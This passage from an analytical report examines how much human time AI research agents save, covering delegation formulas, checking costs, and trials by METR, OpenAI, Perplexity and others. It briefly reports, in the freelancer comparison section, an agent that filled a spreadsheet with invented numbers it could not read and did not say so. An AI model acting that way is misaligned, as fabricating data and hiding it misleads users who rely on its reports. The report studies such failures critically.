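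The most serious objection is that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix something that nobody can fix, or forget to give it access to a necessary file. METR reviews its tasks to remove such faults, but nobody does this for everyday requests. If 15% of the delegated tasks were impossible, the same calculation would raise the 80% horizon for the rest from 16 minutes to 33. If 30% were impossible, the horizon would be about 1 hour 20 minutes, and the gap to METR's scale would shrink to between five- and eightfold. The size of Naam's gap therefore depends heavily on the share of impossible tasks, which nobody outside the companies can estimate well. But at 50% success, removing 30% of the tasks raises the horizon only from 2.2 to 5.7 hours, still a seventh of METR's figure.

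OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. The improvement since March overstates the models' progress if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents usually fail, and understates it if they delegated more ambitious tasks as the agents improved.

The measured task length also depends on what counts as success. OpenAI counted only tasks that agents completed without intervention, so a run that needed one correcting sentence from a researcher would not count. In September, OpenAI said in an earlier report with the same main title that agents could carry out well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Both claims can be true, because a short correction can rescue many hours of work. An employer may care more about how often an agent needs such a correction than about how often it finishes without one.

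### Which parts carry over to research reports

Some of the work in a research report does not depend on this trend. Agents could already collect the transport official's traffic counts from 30 cities when time horizons were much shorter. Faster models and more parallel searches will make such work quicker and cheaper, but longer time horizons will do little to improve it.

The trend should carry over best to the parts of a report that resemble software work. Suppose the official also has ten years of raw sensor data and wants to know whether traffic fell after a charge began. The agent has to clean the data, write an analysis, and detect and correct for sensor failures. Each step depends on the last, and the code either runs or fails. This is much like METR's tasks, so agents will probably be able to complete larger analyses of this kind in 2027. The choice of comparison cities is harder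 to check, so progress there may be slower.

It is less certain that the trend extends to checking citations. A model can usually tell whether a page supports a sentence, so developers could train agents on this task much as they train them to write code. But in the audit by Onweller and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 cited less accurately than the models before them, even as the length of software tasks that models could complete kept growing.

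There is less reason to expect a similar trend in judgment, such as deciding whether London's and Stockholm's figures are comparable or which of 200 findings the official needs. Developers can train models on experts' preferences, but experts often disagree, so their preferences are a much weaker signal than whether a program passes its tests.

Reports also require high reliability. If a report makes 100 independent claims and each has a 99% chance of being right, the report is free of errors only 37% of the time. Raising that to 80% would require each claim to have a 99.8% chance of being right. Not every error matters, but the official would have to find the errors to know which ones do. For this kind of work, the 99% horizon is a better guide than the 50% horizon, and it reaches a given task length about two years later.

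Office work gives a more direct basis for a forecast than software does. In the MIT study by Mertens and colleagues, success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to just over 70% in the five quarters up to the third quarter of 2025. If the log-odds of success kept rising at that rate, success would reach 90% around mid-2029. This forecast is weak because it relies on two rounded figures, and progress may have sped up since.

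## When delegating a task saves time

An agent can save its user time even if many of its drafts fail, because the user can discard a bad draft and write the report by hand. But the user has to write instructions and check every draft, so delegation saves time only if the agent succeeds often enough to make up for the hours spent on that work.

### The expected time of a delegated task

Suppose a person spends *I* hours writing instructions and *V* hours checking the draft. With probability *p* the draft is good enough to use. Otherwise the person does the task by hand, which takes *H* hours. The expected remaining human time is

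*T* = *I* + *V* + (1 − *p*)*H*.

Delegation saves time when *T* is less than *H*, which is the same as

*p* > (*I* + *V*)/*H*.

Suppose the transport official needs 8 hours to write a report by hand, 15 minutes to instruct an agent and 90 minutes to check its draft. If 60% of drafts are good enough and the official writes the report by hand when one isn't, the expected time is 0.25 + 1.5 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.95 hours, a saving of 38%. Delegating saves time only if more than 22% of drafts are good enough (1.75/8). The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

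| Change to the example | Expected human time | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.95 hours | 38% |
| Checking takes 4 hours | 7.45 hours | 7% |
| Only 30% of drafts are good enough | 7.35 hours | 8% |
| A bad draft takes 2 hours to repair | 2.55 hours | 68% |
| The official tries a second time before giving up | 3.73 hours | 53% |

If the agent runs for 15 minutes on an 8-hour task, the speed-up is 32-fold by running time alone, but the official's own speed-up is only 1.6-fold. Even if the agent never failed, the official's speed-up would be only 4.6-fold, because the official would still spend an hour and three-quarters on instructions and checking.

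Patwardhan and colleagues used nearly the same formula for OpenAI's GDPval, with the model's running time in place of the time for instructions. On the 220 released tasks, experts took 404 minutes per task by hand, and graders took 109 minutes to assess a deliverable. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the experts, but its work beat theirs only 39% of the time, so an expert who tried it once and redid the failures would have been 1.12 times as fast as one working alone. Trying a model first would have saved time only if it succeeded more than about 28% of the time. The older model o4-mini, at 29%, would have saved hardly any time, and GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have made the experts slower.

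These speed-ups are probably too low for current models. At GPT-5.2's 70.9%, which includes ties, the same times would give a speed-up of about 1.75. The method also counts a draft as a failure whenever the professional's version is better. But other experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing drafts most often rated them "acceptable but subpar", and many users would accept these.

### Repairs, second attempts and parallel work

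The time saved depends heavily on the assumption that a failed draft is worthless. If the official can repair a bad draft in 2 hours, delegation saves time even if every draft is bad, since 1.75 + 2 hours is less than 8. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) recalculates the GDPval result without assuming how long repairs take. It finds that GPT-5's speed-up is between 1.12, if experts redo every failed draft, and 3.56, if repairs take no time. Even a perfect model of the same speed could not exceed 3.56, because reviewing takes 27% as long as doing the task by hand.

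After a failed attempt, the official faces the same choice as at the start, so a second attempt is worthwhile under the same condition as the first. With up to *n* attempts, the expected time is

*T*ₙ = (*I* + *V*) × (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)/*p* + (1 − *p*)ⁿ*H*.

This assumes that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful because models in METR's tests tended to either always solve a task or always fail it. If a second attempt succeeds only 20% of the time after a first failure, which is below the 22% threshold, trying again wastes time on average. But Patwardhan and colleagues point out that people can improve their instructions after seeing what went wrong, and will probably check faster the second time.

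Waiting 15 minutes for the agent would reduce the official's saving from 38% to 35%. An official who does other work in the meantime can run ten agents at once, but each report still takes 4.95 hours of the official's time. The official can therefore finish about eight reports in a 40-hour week instead of five, however many agents are running.

### Errors that pass the check

The basic formula assumes that checking finds every bad draft. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) counts the cost of redoing a task only when the worker detects the error, and Lijo adds the cost of the errors that nobody detects in time. If a check finds a share *s* of the bad drafts, and each one it misses costs *c* hours later, the expected total is

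*T* = *I* + *V* + (1 − *p*)(*sH* + (1 − *s*)*c*).

Suppose a bad report that reaches the city council leads to 20 hours of corrections and meetings. The table compares four ways of checking a report, using invented detection rates.

| Check | Bad drafts found | Hours before delivery | Expected hours later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.25 | 8.0 | 8.25 |
| 10 minutes | 50% | 2.02 | 4.0 | 6.02 |
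| 90 minutes | 80% | 4.31 | 1.6 | 5.91 |
| 90 minutes, perfect | 100% | 4.95 | 0 | 4.95 |

If the official skips the check, delegating takes longer than writing by hand once time spent after delivery is counted. Timing the work only until delivery would make skipping the check look best and the perfect check look worst, so a study of time savings also has to count the errors in the finished work, both with and without AI.

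A check is worthwhile if it takes less time than it is expected to save:

*V* < (1 − *p*) × *s* × (*c* − *H*).

The 10-minute check saves an expected 2.4 hours and is almost as good overall as the 90-minute one. If a missed error took 40 hours to deal with, the 90-minute check would be better, with a total of 7.5 hours compared with 10. If it took less than 8 hours, neither check would be worthwhile, because redoing the report would take longer than dealing with the error.

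An AI reviewer could be a quick way to check an agent's report. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 of them, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. But Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the official would have to spend time on each one. An AI reviewer may also be worse at catching an agent's errors than planted ones. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that a checker that fails in the same ways as the system it checks will tend to miss the same errors.

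Lijo also works out how long a person should check, using a formula from the theory of searching for hidden objects. The chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If 90 minutes of checking finds 80% of the bad drafts, *κ* is 56 minutes. The best checking time is then

*V** = *κ* ln((1 − *p*)(*c* − *H*)/*κ*),

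or about 92 minutes. If the agent's failure rate fell from 40% to 20%, the best checking time would fall by 39 minutes. But about 8% of all reports would still go out with an undetected serious error, as before, because the official would use the improvement to check less. To send out fewer bad reports, the official would need errors that are easier to find, or a reason to treat them as more costly.

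It would make sense to stop checking only when fewer than about 8% of drafts are bad. By Lijo's method, showing this with 95% confidence would take 38 checked drafts in a row with no serious error. The model also assumes that people find rare errors as easily as common ones. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors are more likely to miss rare errors, so a very accurate agent could be harder to check.

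### What determines checking time

Checking is quicker if the official can look at only a sample of the claims. Suppose 5 of a report's 100 claims are wrong. A random sample of 20 will include at least one of them 68% of the time, and finding one is often enough to show that the report needs more work. But if only one claim is wrong and the recommendation depends on it, the sample will miss it 80% of the time. Checking the least certain claims first would help, but *The Checking Problem* (2026) notes that this is possible only if the tool gives a confidence level for each claim. The official can instead start with the claims that the recommendation depends on.

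People who know the subject check a draft more thoroughly. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), experts more often broke the problem into parts, investigated assumptions and steered the agent. But experts also write faster. An adviser who could write the report in 3 hours and check a draft in 1 hour would need the agent to succeed 42% of the time, nearly twice the official's threshold. Experts may therefore save the least time by using an agent, even though they are best able to check its work.

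Looking for omissions can take almost as long as doing the research because, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs note in *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), omissions leave nothing in the text to inspect. All seven errors that every system in Litvak's test missed were omissions. This hardly matters if the official needs only a few reliable examples of congestion charges, but if the report must include every city that has tried one, the official has to repeat much of the search.

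*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that linking claims to passages saves time. In the experiment, 162 people judged AI-generated answers about science articles, and 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three relevant paragraphs, and the third had an AI-written explanation of the answer.

| Help for the checker | Seconds per answer | Correct judgments | Answers accepted |
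|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three relevant paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% |

At these speeds, checking 100 claims would take 76 minutes with full articles and 55 minutes with passages. Checking a real report would take longer because its claims come from dozens of documents, some much longer than a news article. The passages hardly affected overall accuracy. People who used the AI explanations were faster still, but they accepted far more than 70% of the answers when only 70% were right, and they missed more of the wrong ones. The effect was largest for answers that combined information from several parts of an article, as much of a research report does. The model that wrote the explanations had been told to justify each answer, so explanations that also gave the case against it might have misled fewer people.

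*HANSEL* (2026) tested an interface that shows interactive evidence for web agents' answers. In half of the trials they answered correctly, participants finished checking without leaving the interface, compared with 5% for the ordinary interface. They also finished faster.

### How well people find errors

In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They did about as badly on omissions as on false statements. By the formula, a 90-minute check that finds 30% of bad drafts would be worth slightly less to the official than the time it takes.

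How people check an agent's work matters a lot. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), participants reviewed office tasks in which an agent had made mistakes. Those who looked only at the output found the mistake in 1 of 10 cases. Those who also looked at the agent's steps found it in 4 of 8, and those who compared different sources, such as the output and the original request, found it in 17 of 23. Participants chose their own methods, so the more careful ones may simply have compared more.

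Many people follow AI advice without checking it. *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes reasoning experiments in which participants could consult a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. PsyPost reports that people without AI answered about 46% of the questions correctly. With the chatbot, accuracy rose to 71% when its advice was right and fell to about 31% when it was wrong. In the first study, people who opened the chat followed wrong advice about 80% of the time.

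Access to AI advice can make people less willing to admit that they don't know something, even when they are rewarded for accuracy. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with access to mostly wrong AI advice almost stopped saying that they did not know. They gave more wrong answers and were more confident in them. Participants who were rewarded for accuracy consulted the AI less and answered more accurately, but they still admitted ignorance much less often than people without AI.

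Citations can also make people trust an answer more than they should. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Misplaced trust is a particular risk with deep research reports, which contain many working links that do not support the claims they are cited for.

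People may also check less than they say. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a US survey from May 2025 in which about 75% of those who answered the question said they checked AI output at least some of the time. But even in academic peer review, where checking is part of the job, 23 of 30 reviewers surveyed for *GhostCite* (2026) did not check references thoroughly. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), 88% of 203 reviewers named lack of time as an obstacle to verifying citations.

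Trusting an agent too much makes a person look more productive than they are. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that could look up nine figures in each brief written by another model. The drafts were wrong 30% of the time. When Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3%, it checked about seven fewer figures per brief and let an error through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Based on the times given in its instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes later. The experiment did not involve people, but people who believe an agent is more reliable than it is have the same reason to check less.

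Checking too much also wastes time. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, points out that people usually know when they have finished writing something, but not when they have checked enough. Whether using AI is worthwhile depends on its success rate and the checking time, which both vary widely between tasks. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) therefore goes too far in using Feigh's argument to conclude that AI is more trouble than it is worth.

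### When colleagues do the checking

A person can also save their own time by leaving the check to someone else. Suppose the official sends an unchecked draft to three colleagues, each of whom spends 90 minutes checking it, and one of them rewrites it if it is bad. The official spends only 15 minutes, but the group spends an expected 7.95 hours, almost as long as writing the report by hand. If only the official had checked it, the expected total would have been 4.95 hours.

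*AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) popularized the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to do the real work. Its figures come from an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers, conducted in August and September 2025 by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40% had received workslop in the previous month. Each incident took about two hours to resolve, and the monthly cost was $186 per employee, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000.

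The $9 million figure works out only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop, which makes the average across all employees about $74 a month. The two-hour figure is also uncertain. BetterUp presents it as the time per incident, but *Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025) describes the survey question as covering the whole month.

Collins has two more serious objections. The survey covered unhelpful work that respondents believed was AI-generated, but not what they would have received without AI. Colleagues who send careless AI reports might have sent careless reports of their own. The survey also left out good AI-generated work and the time it saved. It therefore shows that many workers receive poor work they attribute to AI, but it cannot support the claim in the article's title that AI lowers productivity. BetterUp also sells training that it presents as a remedy.

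There is some independent evidence that the burden moves to colleagues. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 19%, described AI as moving work to the recipient instead of removing it. Some had to verify claims or redo the work. One objected even to a label asking the recipient to verify AI-generated content, because the sender had not proofread it. Such incidents also made some recipients more suspicious of the sender's later work, so they would presumably spend longer checking it.

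## Time savings measured in research and office work

When researchers time people doing office work, they often find that AI saves about a quarter of their time. Figures close to 90% come from studies that compare a person's time with an agent's running time, or estimate how long the person would have taken. The best-designed experiments used the oldest tools, and none tested a dedicated deep research agent, so the evidence on how much time these agents save their users is mostly indirect.

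### Randomized experiments

People who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't in skill and kind of work, and random assignment removes that problem.

In 2023 researchers ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which collaborated on the study and employs one of its authors. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) revisits the results, which the journal *Organization Science* published in March 2026. Some consultants worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On a product-development exercise, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks and worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 32% higher.

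A second task had the opposite result. The consultants had to advise on brand strategy using a spreadsheet and clues in interview notes. GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed a crucial point in the interviews, and many consultants accepted its answer. Consultants without AI answered correctly 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who had also received the introduction to writing prompts. The introduction apparently did not teach them when to distrust GPT-4's answers.

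GPT-4 is far behind current models, so these rates are out of date. But the second task is more like research than the first, because a report also has to reconcile different kinds of evidence. Finishing a draft 25% sooner is not worthwhile if the draft is twice as likely to reach the wrong conclusion.

In an October 2024 experiment reported in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people from an online panel to work with either another person or an AI agent running on GPT-4o. Each team had 40 minutes to make as many ads as possible for a think tank's annual report, with prizes based on both number and quality. The agent could see the shared workspace, send messages, write text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit ads.

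According to the October 2026 version of the paper, people working with the agent each submitted 50% more ads. Independent raters scored their text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. The text of their ads was also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times. Ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well.

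The 50% compares people working with the agent to people working in human pairs. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it does not measure how much time AI saves. The published figures imply about 5.8 ads per person with the agent and 3.8 per person in a human pair, or about 7.6 per pair. An employer who replaced one person in a pair with this agent would therefore have got about three-quarters of the ads for half the labour, which may be a good deal. A person working alone without AI might also have made more than 3.8 ads, since they would not have needed a partner's approval for each one.

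In the experiment, people working with an agent sent 56% more messages than people with a human partner and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. Among them, those whose messages focused on the task made better ads than those who were more sociable. People who delegated more of the writing got better text, but their ads were also more alike. If research reports follow the same pattern, a firm whose analysts all rely on one agent could get better individual reports that tend to miss the same things.

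A trial with a large company's own employees would be closer to normal office work. Bojinov (2026) registered one, *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, for 17 to 27 February 2026. The company, which the public entry does not name, expected about 2,000 of its roughly 7,000 employees to take part and planned to assign them randomly to four groups. The trial compares agents built with local knowledge, a centrally developed agent, and Microsoft's standard Copilot. Its main outcome is the quality of the work, and time is a secondary outcome.

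The registration contains no results. Any later results may not show how much time AI saves, because the plan has all participants use generative AI. The trial can show whether a custom agent is better than a standard tool, which is useful to a company that has already decided to buy one of them.

### Freelancers and agents on the same tasks

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares how long people and agents took to do the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, hired 48 freelancers, three for each task, recorded their screens and let them use any software they liked. They tested four agent systems: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

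On tasks that both people and agents completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o (96.2% less) and $2.39 with Claude (90.4% less).

These figures compare a person's working time and fee with an agent's running time and computing bill, but they leave out checking the agent's work. If a check took 27% as long as doing the task by hand, as in OpenAI's GDPval, it would cost $6.69 per task at the freelancers' rates and bring the total with Claude to $9.08. The saving would fall from 90% to 63%, even if every result passed the check.

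The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', and some failures were hard to notice. One agent could not read scanned bills, so it filled a spreadsheet with plausible invented numbers and didn't mention it. Another had trouble extracting figures from company reports the user had supplied, so it searched the web for other copies. Those reports were public, so the search might only have wasted time. If the reports had been private, the agent would have found either nothing or the wrong documents.

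The freelancers also did useful work that nobody had asked for, which a comparison of completion times doesn't measure. Two of the three who designed a company's web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while all the agents made pages for laptops only.

About a quarter of the freelancers in the study (24.5%) chose to use AI tools. Three-quarters of these used AI for individual steps, such as getting ideas for a logo, and worked 24.3% faster than people without AI. The rest had AI do the whole task and worked 17.7% slower than people without AI. Their work changed from making things to reviewing and debugging the AI's output. This slowdown is the study's best-known warning, but it applies to the freelancers, not the agent systems.

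By these percentages, the speed-up comes from about nine people and the slowdown from about three, which is too few to show that delegating a whole task slows people down. The freelancers also chose how to use AI. Wang and colleagues suggest that those who handed over entire tasks tended to have less expertise, so they might have been slow without AI too. Wang and colleagues also attribute part of the slowdown to time spent checking and correcting.

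A small test showed a way to reduce that time. Manus had failed some of the data analysis tasks, in one case because it got stuck looking for the right files. When a person collected the files first, Manus produced a correct spreadsheet and finished the analysis 68.7% faster than a person alone. The transport official could likewise give an agent the official evaluations from London and Stockholm instead of relying on it to find them.

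### Evidence reviews for the British government

The timed comparison closest to a deep research report involved only two people. In *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025), two junior researchers at the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organization, separately reviewed the evidence on how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. They did the reviews between January and March 2024, and the Department for Culture, Media and Sport supported the study.

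Both researchers had about two years' experience there and received the same instructions and templates. One worked without AI, while the other used ChatGPT, Claude 2, and two tools for finding academic papers, Elicit and Consensus. Each recorded the hours spent on every phase.

| Phase | Without AI (hours) | With AI (hours) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for studies | 23 | 16 | −30% |
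| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 | +40% |
| Analyzing them | 34 | 15 | −56% |
| Combining the findings | 32.5 | 18.5 | −43% |
| Revising the draft | 18.25 | 27 | +48% |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 | −23% |

Up to the first draft, the time saving was 36%. But the government departments that received the drafts considered the AI-assisted one weaker, and the extra revisions took up almost 9 of the 36 hours saved. Few studies track the work through these revisions, and even this one counts only the two researchers' hours, not those of the senior staff who reviewed both drafts or the officials who commented on them.

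Egan and colleagues judged the final reviews similar in quality, but only 4 of the 38 studies cited across the two reviews appeared in both. The researcher without AI had considered 77 candidates and the one with AI only 35, so part of the time saved may have come from looking at fewer studies. Egan and colleagues suggest that the AI tools' summaries may have made it easier to reject irrelevant papers early. A shorter list is an advantage for someone who needs a few good studies, but it could leave a serious gap for someone who needs all of them, and neither the recorded hours nor the quality rating would show it.

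Only one person used each method, so nobody can tell how much of the 23% was due to AI. Two colleagues might differ by that much anyway. Egan and colleagues call their comparison a case study and do not generalize from it. The tools are also old, and the researcher who used them spent four hours choosing them.

A current agent could produce a first draft in minutes, so the time saved would depend mainly on how long revision takes. If an agent had done all the work up to the draft instantly and revision had still taken 27 hours, the saving would have been 77%. If revision had taken twice as long because the researcher had not helped write the draft, the saving would have been 54%.

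Avis (2026) tested AI tools on more reviews but did not compare hours in as much detail. The study used chatbots, AI research assistants and tools for systematic reviews on 19 outputs from K4DD, a programme that prepares rapid evidence reports for decisions on development and diplomacy. The tools showed promise in the early stages of research but were of limited use for complex questions with many parts. In the review by Egan and colleagues, however, AI saved the most time after the search. The two findings may be compatible, since summarizing one paper is much easier than answering a question that depends on many, such as the official's question about congestion charges.

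### Perplexity's study of its own agent

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest time savings, from Perplexity's general agent, Computer. The study used 90 days of the company's records, from 27 February to 27 May. Jeremy Yang works at Harvard, and the other three authors work at Perplexity.

People tend to give an agent harder tasks than they give a search assistant, so comparing all sessions would be misleading. The researchers looked for users who had sent almost the same opening request to both Perplexity Search and Computer. They turned each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then kept pairs of requests with a similarity above 0.99, where 1 is the maximum. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* (2026) reports that the sample contained 10,000 pairs from 8,357 people,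 and describes the matching as a real strength.

On these matched requests, Perplexity's systems recorded Computer working autonomously for an average of 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds. Yang and colleagues also report that Computer cut the time to complete a task by 87%, from 269 minutes to 36, and the cost by 94%. For programming, the time fell from 596 minutes to 48.

The researchers estimated how long people would have taken, rather than observing it. The lead author, writing on Substack as jeremyzyang, explains the method in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*. The team sorted the agent's tool calls into searching, which Perplexity Search already does, and doing, which a person with only Search would have to do by hand. They then assumed how long an experienced person would need for each "doing" action. They also assumed that the user spends 10 minutes overseeing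 the agent. The 36 minutes are apparently the 26 minutes of recorded running time plus those 10.

The study measured how long the software ran, but it assumed how long a person would have taken to do the same work and how much human work remained. The method also credits the agent for every action, necessary or not. If an agent writes a script, abandons it and writes another, the estimate includes the time a person would have needed to write both. An inefficient agent can therefore appear to save more time than an efficient one.

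The team checked the result in two other ways. A language model that read only the requests gave similar estimates of how long the work would take a person. In interviews, 25 active users described how they had done such work before, and their answers implied that Computer was 5 to 300 times faster. Neither check involved timing anyone, and people who use a product regularly are likely to remember the old way as slower than it was.

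The researchers also calculated that the time saving would disappear only if they had overestimated the human times about sevenfold, or if oversight took four hours, about 24 times as long as they assumed. This makes it likely that Computer is faster on many of these tasks. But they changed only one assumption at a time, so the calculation doesn't show what happens if several are too optimistic. It also leaves out the time spent redoing failed work. The table combines more cautious assumptions, using the length of a check from GDPval and an invented failure rate.

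| Assumptions | Time by hand (minutes) | Time with Computer (minutes) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 269 | 36 | 87% |
| Checking takes 27% of the time by hand | 269 | 99 | 63% |
| The user also redoes one task in five by hand | 269 | 152 | 43% |
| The time by hand is also only half the estimate | 135 | 89 | 34% |

The savings in the last row are close to those in studies that timed people. All four rows are for a user who waits for the agent. A user who does something else in the meantime saves more, although in 38% of Computer sessions the agent paused at least once to ask for permission or information.

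Yang and colleagues also report that Computer's responses were better than Search's, because users were dissatisfied with 1.3% of Computer's and 2.9% of Search's. They inferred dissatisfaction from the user's next message, for example if it corrected the answer or repeated the request. As PPC Land points out, a user who accepts a polished but wrong result counts as satisfied. The figure for Search also seems low given the time estimates, which imply that Search left its users with more than four hours of work on an average matched task. Perhaps many users wanted only an answer and would never have done the rest of the work.

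There are other reasons not to apply the 87% to office work in general. The users were early adopters, many of them paying customers and heavy users. The estimate covers only requests that people sent to both products, and someone who sends the same request twice may be comparing the products or dissatisfied with the first answer. The study includes no competing product, and Perplexity benefits from showing that its paid agent beats its basic search tool.

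Agents may do more to expand the range of work people take on than to save them time. In a sample of requests to Computer, 23% involved an activity that the same user had never attempted with Search, and 59% fell outside the user's main occupation, compared with 50% for Search. People who adopted Computer also went on to use Search more than similar people who had not. A task that the user would otherwise have skipped may be valuable, but doing it with an agent adds to their hours instead of saving time.

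Self-reports are weaker evidence than any of the evidence above. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced that AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks a year, based on a trial with 20,000 of them. The figure averages the participants' own estimates of the time they saved each day, and they could not know how long the same work would have taken without AI. The department published the result as part of a plan to save £45 billion through modernization. Two weeks is about 4% of a working year, much less than the 23% saved on an evidence review, as one would expect if AI helped with only some of a civil servant's tasks.

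### Do novices or experts gain more?

In the consulting experiment, people who scored in the lower half on an initial test improved by 31% with GPT-4, and those in the upper half improved by 11%. If the two groups had started at 60 and 80 points, they would have ended at about 79 and 89, and the gap would have halved. Ju and Aral also cite three other studies in which less skilled workers gained more. In Noy and Zhang's experiment with professional writing tasks, AI cut the time by 40% and raised quality by 18%. In a study of customer support by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, AI raised productivity by 15%. The third study, by Choi and Schwarcz, was on legal analysis, which is closer to research.

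These studies tested AI that helps people as they work. A novice gets suggestions that an expert would not need, but still does the task and sees each step. With an agent, the person mainly writes instructions and checks the result, and both require knowledge that a novice may lack. Consistent with this, the freelancers who delegated whole tasks took longer and seem to have been less expert, though there were only about three of them.

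An invented example shows how the pattern could change. Suppose the official takes 8 hours to write the report by hand and a newcomer takes 16. An agent's draft is good enough 60% of the time. The official checks it for 90 minutes and catches 80% of bad drafts, while the newcomer checks it for 3 hours and catches 40%. Including 15 minutes for instructions, the newcomer saves 64% of the time spent before delivery and the official saves 46%, so the newcomer seems to gain more, as in the earlier studies.

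Counting the errors that pass the check can change who saves more time. If each error takes up 20 hours later, the newcomer's saving falls to 34% and the official's to 26%. At 40 hours per error, the newcomer saves 4% and the official 6%. Whether agents favor novices may therefore depend on how much time mistakes take up later, and an experiment that ends at delivery would not show this.

None of the agent studies tests this directly. Ju and Aral recruited members of the public, not a mix of novices and advertising professionals. Yang and colleagues found that people use Computer for work outside their own occupations, but did not establish whether that work was any good. An experiment would have to randomly assign research agents among both newcomers and specialists, measure the time until someone had used the report, and count the errors found afterwards.

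## What faster agents have done for software and AI research output

Programmers and AI researchers use agents more heavily than almost anyone else, and their work leaves detailed records. A software company's systems log every change to the code, who reviewed it, whether anyone later reversed it and when users received it. These records make it possible to compare how much work people do with AI to how much they finish, which is much harder for research reports.

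### METR's trials of experienced developers

The best-known experiment on AI and programming found that AI slowed developers down. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do in their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

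The tools in that trial are long out of date, but the mistaken belief is still a good reason to distrust self-reported time savings. Even at the time, the trial could not show that AI slowed developers in general. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what repeated trials might find if their results varied as much as those of medical and economic trials. The 95% range for task time with AI is from 55% less to 193% more, and the probability of a slowdown is 66% to 79%.

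METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The table shows the results that METR (2026) published in February.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

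Both of the newer intervals include an effect of zero, but METR believes the true savings were larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that gained most from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more of them to refuse. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it.

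Leaving such tasks out of a trial can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has one task that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI, and another that takes 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI. AI cuts the total from 30 hours to 11, a saving of 63%. If the developer submits only the second task, the measured saving is 10%.

Agents also made working time harder to record, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably speed developers up, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

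### A trial in which everyone has AI

In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, the median respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable as it would be otherwise. METR gives reasons to doubt that the gain is that large.

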